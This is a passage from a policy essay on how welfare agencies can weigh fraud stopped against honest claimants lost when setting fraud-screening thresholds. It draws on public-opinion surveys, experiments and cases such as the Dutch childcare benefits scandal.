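Economists often assume that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, *w* is 2 for someone with half the average income and 2.5 for someone with 40% of it. A screen with the same error rates could therefore be worth having in one programme and harmful in another whose claimants are slightly poorer.

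The value of *f* depends on who is cheating. Few people would count a crime ring's profit as a benefit to society, but a cleaner who hides a few hours of work may need the money about as much as an honest claimant does. A government may still decide to give no weight to anything obtained by lying, which means setting *f* to zero. That raises *vF* to 1.2, but the screen still fails at *w* = 2.5.

If *w* is less than *k*, the formula counts every lost claimant as a gain. That would be a reason to question the whole programme rather than let a faulty screen shrink it at random.

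Two adjustments to *vH* matter in practice. First, people who correctly decide that a small sum isn't worth the trouble lose less than the full benefit, while those who wrongly believe they don't qualify lose nearly all of it. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2018) develops a framework for valuing changes in take-up that allows for such mistakes, and calibrates it with a field experiment on 30,000 elderly Americans who probably qualified for food assistance but were not receiving it. Second, a penalty adds to the harm. Michigan's wrongful fraud findings could cost a claimant five times her benefit, which would multiply *vH* by five.

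The weights also change if the programme has a fixed budget and a waiting list. Money that an honest claimant loses then goes to the next person in the queue, so the value of a pound to that person replaces *k* in both formulas. If a pound is worth 2.5 to the excluded claimant and 2 to the next in line, *vH* is only 0.5 and *vF* is 1.8. The screen then needs a ratio of 0.28 and passes easily. The person who lost her place is still worse off, but the programme as a whole does more good.

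### How much fraud Americans would accept

An agency could ask the public for the weights instead of deriving them. Sebastian Jilke, Elizabeth Bell and their co-authors surveyed 2,250 Americans about documentation requirements, not algorithms. Jilke and Bell describe the results in a guest article for Moynihan's newsletter, *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?* The researchers asked respondents to imagine that cutting paperwork would bring 1,000 more eligible people into a programme but also let in some ineligible ones. On average, respondents would accept about 192 ineligible people.

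Jilke and Bell present this as a sign that the public tolerates some fraud for the sake of access, and it does rule out zero tolerance. But someone who thought the two errors equally bad would accept 1,000 ineligible people. Accepting only 192 means treating one false payment as about five times as bad as one exclusion. That makes *vH*/*vF* 0.19 in the decision rule, and the example screen passes comfortably.

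The survey doesn't show why respondents weighted fraud so heavily. They may not put a very high value on money going to eligible people. With *k* at 1.2 and *f* at 0.2, their answer implies that *w* is only about 1.4. Or they may think cheating is wrong in itself, whatever it costs. If *w* is 2, *f* would have to be about −3 to produce the same answer.

The average also combines answers that differed widely by party and wording. Democrats and independents gave similar answers whether the question mentioned "welfare" or a specific programme. Republicans would accept 3 ineligible people per 1,000 when the question mentioned "welfare", 16 when it mentioned SNAP and 107 when it mentioned unemployment insurance. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so this is good evidence that a name can change the apparent weight by a factor of 35. An agency could hardly base a threshold on a weight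 that varies so much with wording.

When researchers asked respondents to vote, 1,021 opposed reducing the paperwork and 941 supported it, according to Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility*. A larger share of supporters than opponents were willing to pay extra tax for their preferred outcome.

*The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs* (Gaduh, Hanna and Olken, 2024) found a very different weight in Indonesia, where respondents would accept $2 of extra losses to corruption for every extra $1 that reached beneficiaries. The study surveyed over 28,000 people who run welfare programmes and over 19,000 who receive support from them, and the two groups gave similar answers. Their answers concerned money that goes missing, including through corrupt officials, so the comparison with false claims is rough.

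| Whose weights | Harm of one exclusion, if one false payment counts as 1 | Does the example screen pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula with *w* = 2 | 0.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| Formula with *w* = 2.5 | 1.3 | No |
| Average American respondent | 0.19 | Yes |
| Republicans asked about "welfare" | 0.003 | Yes |
| Republicans asked about unemployment insurance | 0.11 | Yes |
| Indonesian administrators and beneficiaries | 2 | No |

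### Why the polls disagree

Ordinary opinion polls cannot supply a weight because they ask only which goal matters more, and American polls from 2026 disagree on which goal the majority puts first. In January, soon after Minnesota's fraud scandal became national news, Change Research's *The Fraud Prevention vs. Access Debate* (2026) found that 53% of voters put preventing fraud first and 41% put access first. In May, a Fox News poll found that 56% put eligible people's benefits first and 43% put fraud prevention first. KFF's *Costs Are the Top Health Care Issue for Voters in the Midterms* (2026) found that 71% put access to Medicaid first, including a slim majority of Republicans.

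The wording may explain much of this gap. Fox News and KFF told people that preventing fraud could hurt some eligible people. Change Research mentioned only stricter rules that would limit access, which respondents could take to mean access for cheats. Manhattan Institute's *Welfare Poll* (2026) mentioned no downside, and 53% chose a crackdown on waste, fraud and abuse, while 31% wanted to make it easier for eligible people to get benefits. But the polls also differed in timing and subject, so nobody can say how much is due to wording alone.

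In *Citizen ReConnect, Cultural Biases and Administrative Burdens*, Belardinelli and Lodge (2026) tested whether information about errors changes people's minds. Each of 2,329 people in the UK read one of two proposals. One would make Universal Credit claimants provide evidence of job-seeking, attend more health assessments and take part in drug screening. The other would remove the means test for legal aid in divorce and domestic abuse cases. Some people read only the proposal, while others also read about one or both of its likely errors. The table shows average approval on a scale from one to five.

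| Information given | Stricter Universal Credit | Easier legal aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| The error that would fall | 3.66 | 3.60 |
| The error that would rise | 3.38 | 2.94 |
| Both | 3.30 | 3.17 |

Belardinelli and Lodge conclude that support falls when either error increases, and that good news about the other error does not make up for it. The legal aid results support this fairly well. But for Universal Credit, none of the differences was statistically significant, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about it. Telling people that eligible claimants would lose out did not clearly reduce their support for stricter rules.

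The experiment also can't show which error people think is worse. Only the Universal Credit group read about more eligible people losing out, and only the legal aid group read about more undeserving people getting support. The legal aid text called those people "wealthy", which probably made the error sound worse. No participant was told how many people either error would affect. People's general outlook explained their views better than the party they supported did. Those who favoured equality tended to oppose stricter rules, while those who valued obedience or self-reliance tended to support them.

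### What claimants would accept

People who depend on a programme may weigh its errors differently than other people do. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) gives the full results of the surveys that the Max Planck Society summarised. In those surveys, 3,249 people weighed faster decisions against more wrongful rejections. The results show how people compare a delay with a wrongful rejection, both of which screens cause, but they do not give a value for *vH*/*vF* because fraud was not part of the choice.

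In a representative sample of 987 Americans, respondents would accept a wrongful rejection rate 2.4 percentage points higher to get a decision one week sooner. In a British sample of 1,462 people asked about Universal Credit, respondents would accept a rate five points higher for the same gain in speed. In both countries, claimants and non-claimants differed by about six points on a 100-point scale in their willingness to choose AI.

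Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK. British claimants judged non-claimants' willingness accurately, while American claimants underestimated it by 4.8 points. Telling British respondents that people could appeal to a human made no significant difference, even though they believed this, so an agency should not assume that the option to appeal will make automated screening acceptable.

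The third survey asked 800 Americans to choose between two AI systems, which removes any general dislike of AI from the comparison. Claimants gave nearly as much weight to accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much to speed. *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* (Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 2,093 current or former Universal Credit claimants tended to prefer an accurate decision to a fast one. They even more clearly preferred letting officials use discretion over treating every case the same way.

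The million-claim example counts honest claimants who give up but omits the 39,200 who are flagged and persevere. These answers provide a way to include them. If a week's wait is as bad as a 2.4% to 5% chance of wrongful rejection, delaying all of them by one week does as much harm as 940 to 1,960 exclusions. Adding even the lower figure makes the screen fail at *w* = 2, where it had narrowly passed. The calculation is rough because respondents were imagining a single application and may not have thought carefully about small percentages, but it suggests that an agency should count delays to people it eventually clears.

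### Whose weights should count

Taxpayers fund the programme and elect the people who run it, which is a good reason to use the public's weights. Claimants also have a reason to give false payments too little weight, since they bear only a small part of the cost. But Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a majority who rarely claim support may misjudge how a wrongful flag affects someone.

The Dutch childcare scandal shows how badly weights based on majority opinion can turn out. In Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021), the public administration expert Martijn van der Steen argued that managers, ministers and parliament had all pushed for the harsh approach. The public had also demanded zero tolerance. A survey at the time would probably have produced a *vH*/*vF* close to zero, so the parents' losses would hardly have counted.

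Claimants know far more than anyone else about how much a family suffers from six weeks without money, which is a factual question. How much a pound for a poor family should count against a pound for a taxpayer is a value judgment that elected politicians should make. An agency could therefore base its estimate of *w* partly on interviews with people it has wrongly flagged and ask ministers to approve the final weights. It could then publish the weights so that critics can see whether it chose them to justify a screen it had already bought.

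### What a legal entitlement changes

Some people would reject this calculation. If the law promises support to everyone who qualifies, an agency that refuses an eligible claimant has broken the law, and catching two fraudsters does not excuse that. A debtor who failed to pay an honest creditor could not defend himself in court by showing that he had also refused two false claims.

A legal right to support can't mean that *H* must be zero, because that would forbid every check. Any check sometimes fails an honest person, and even a careful caseworker makes mistakes. But the entitlement has conditions, such as low income, and somebody has to find out whether a claimant meets them.

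An agency's duties to claimants can limit what it may do to reduce *F*. Criminal trials also convict some innocent people, and most countries accept this only because defendants hear the evidence, can answer it and can appeal. By the same reasoning, an agency should tell a claimant why it doubts her, give her a fair chance to respond, and restore her money quickly if the agency was wrong. It should not treat silence as proof of fraud or knowingly leave a mistake uncorrected because correcting it is expensive. These duties hold whatever the ratio of *F* to *H*. The agency can then use the decision rule to help choose among the screens that satisfy them.

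The weighing should also include limits on how unequally the harm falls. In the example, about 2% of honest claimants lose their support because of the screen. If that were 1% of most claimants and 15% of disabled ones, many people would object even if the total passed the test, and in Britain the agency might also have trouble meeting its equality duty. Because the rule adds everyone together, the agency would miss this problem unless it also applied the rule to each group.

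Legal rights are useful only if they are enforced. As a post on the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law points out, Dutch law already prohibited discrimination against people with two nationalities and was designed to protect citizens from government abuse, but it did not protect the parents in the benefits scandal.

The argument from rights is also weaker for some kinds of support. A discretionary business grant with a limited budget gives applicants no general right to be paid, though they still deserve honest treatment. Americans also disagree about whether basic support is a right. In the Manhattan Institute's poll, 48% said that everyone has a right to a basic standard of living that government should guarantee, while 41% said that helping people in need is good but not an obligation.

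### Whether fraud costs a programme its support

Defenders of strict screening can reply that it also protects honest claimants. If voters see a programme as full of fraud, they may let politicians cut it, and every honest claimant then loses. On this view, *vF* should include the damage fraud does to voters' support for the programme, as well as the money lost.

By the formula, the example screen fails at *w* = 2.5 and would pass only if this damage raised *vF* from 1 to about 1.55. Each pound of fraud would have to cost honest claimants or taxpayers the equivalent of another 55p through lost support. That is possible after a large scandal, but it seems high for a claimant who misreports a few hours of work.

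Some evidence supports the reply. In the Indonesian study, mentioning corruption lowered people's view of a programme's success as much as cutting the aid it distributed by over 26 percentage points. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) found in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* that simplifying access to American programmes increased the stigma attached to them. People who attached more stigma to the programmes were also more likely to favour rules that could reduce access. Making a programme easier to use could therefore weaken public support for it, although widening eligibility reduced stigma.

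But people in Indonesia were not sensitive to the amount of corruption. If voters elsewhere react the same way, preventing a scandal may protect a programme, while reducing routine fraud from 3% to 2% would do little for its reputation. Many voters already greatly overestimate the problem. In the Manhattan Institute's poll, 48% thought most welfare spending goes to waste, fraud and abuse, whereas SNAP's error rate is 10.6%, even counting honest mistakes. Belief in widespread fraud does not always turn people against access. In the Fox News poll, 71% thought welfare fraud was very or extremely common, yet most still put eligible people first.

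Strict rules may not win much trust either. In *Burden Without Backlash?*, Hansen and Halling (2026) gave 1,624 members of the Danish public and 409 welfare recipients descriptions of how a programme treated a claimant. Stricter demands made the process seem fairer but did not change the public's trust in government. In *Unpacking the effects of burdensome state actions on citizens' policy perceptions*, Sievert (2023) found that sanctions made Germany's employment agency seem less legitimate. None of these studies measured whether stricter checks saved a programme from cuts.

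Wrongful accusations can also destroy political support, as the fall of the Dutch government showed. An agency that adds political damage to *vF* should therefore add it to *vH* as well. The case for adding it to *vF* is strongest for organised schemes like Feeding Our Future, where the sums are large and the publicity is damaging.

### Choosing the threshold

An agency can also use the rule to set its threshold. The next table uses the three thresholds from the million-claim example and again assumes that 20% of wrongly flagged claimants give up and 1% of the other honest claimants stay away. The last column shows how many extra false claims the screen stops for each extra honest claimant it loses, compared with the threshold in the row above.

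| Threshold | False claims stopped | Honest claimants lost | *F*/*H* | Extra *F* per extra *H* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 10,000 | 11,662 | 0.86 | |
| Middle | 16,000 | 19,110 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Loose | 18,000 | 47,040 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

An agency should loosen its threshold only if the figure in the last column exceeds *vH*/*vF*. At *w* = 2, moving from strict to middle is barely worthwhile, and moving to loose would do far more harm than good. Even the average respondent in Jilke and Bell's survey, whose weight is 0.19, should reject the loose threshold, because stopping the last 2,000 false claims loses nearly 28,000 honest claimants. This holds even though the threshold's overall ratio, 0.38, is above that weight.

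The strict threshold hardly improves the overall ratio, because the table is based on the assumption that fear keeps the same share of people away at every threshold. If that share fell in proportion to wrongful flags, only 0.2% would stay away at the strict threshold, and its ratio would rise to about 2.6. Nobody has measured how fear changes with the number of wrongful flags, and people may react more to the worst story they have heard.

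### Choosing what a flag does

Changing what happens after a flag may help more than changing the threshold. Suppose the agency keeps the middle threshold but continues to pay people while it checks them, as HMRC now does with Child Benefit. Suppose also that only 5% of wrongly flagged claimants then give up, only 0.2% of the others stay away, and the number of false claims stopped falls from 16,000 to 12,000 because some fraudsters take the money and disappear. *H* falls to 4,312 and the ratio rises to 2.8. The screen stops a quarter fewer false claims, but it now passes even if *w* is as high as 3.9.

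The gain would be smaller for large single payments such as tax refunds, where paying first could cut *F* by much more than a quarter.

### Deciding whether to switch it on

Researchers have measured the effects of a few systems well enough to apply the rule to them. Schools that demanded proof of income with every meal application lost many eligible children and kept out no measurable number of ineligible ones. With *F* close to zero, that requirement fails under almost any weights, including those of the average respondent in Jilke and Bell's survey. The first IRS test of requiring proof that a child lived with the claimant did better. It prevented an estimated $2.10 to $3 of wrong claims for every $1 of valid claims it deterred, so with *k* and *f* as before, it would pass at *w* = 3. This result is probably too generous, because the IRS figures are likely to understate the loss to eligible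 people, and the ratio ignores the work of the many who sent proof.

An agency without a good estimate of *H* can still calculate how many honest claimants the screen could lose before it failed. At *w* = 2.5, the limit for the example screen is about 12,300. If 9,800 flagged people give up, the screen would reach that limit once about 2,500 others stayed away out of fear, or roughly one in 370 of the unflagged honest claimants. A take-up survey could easily miss a loss that small. An agency in this position should soften the consequence first, or start in randomly chosen areas and expand only if the results are good.

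A screen that narrowly passes can also fail once running costs are counted. At *w* = 2, the example screen produces a net gain of about 700 times the average benefit, or about £700,000 if the average benefit is £1,000. Checking 65,000 flagged claims at £20 each would cost £1.3 million.

If a screen replaces a harsher check, such as the old compulsory appointment for Universal Credit advances, *F* and *H* should measure the change from that check. The new screen may let in more false claims but bring back honest claimants. If it lets in 3,000 more false claims and brings back 5,000 honest claimants, the agency accepts 0.6 false payments for each honest claimant regained. With *vH*/*vF* at 0.8, the new screen is worth having even though it stops less fraud than the appointment did.
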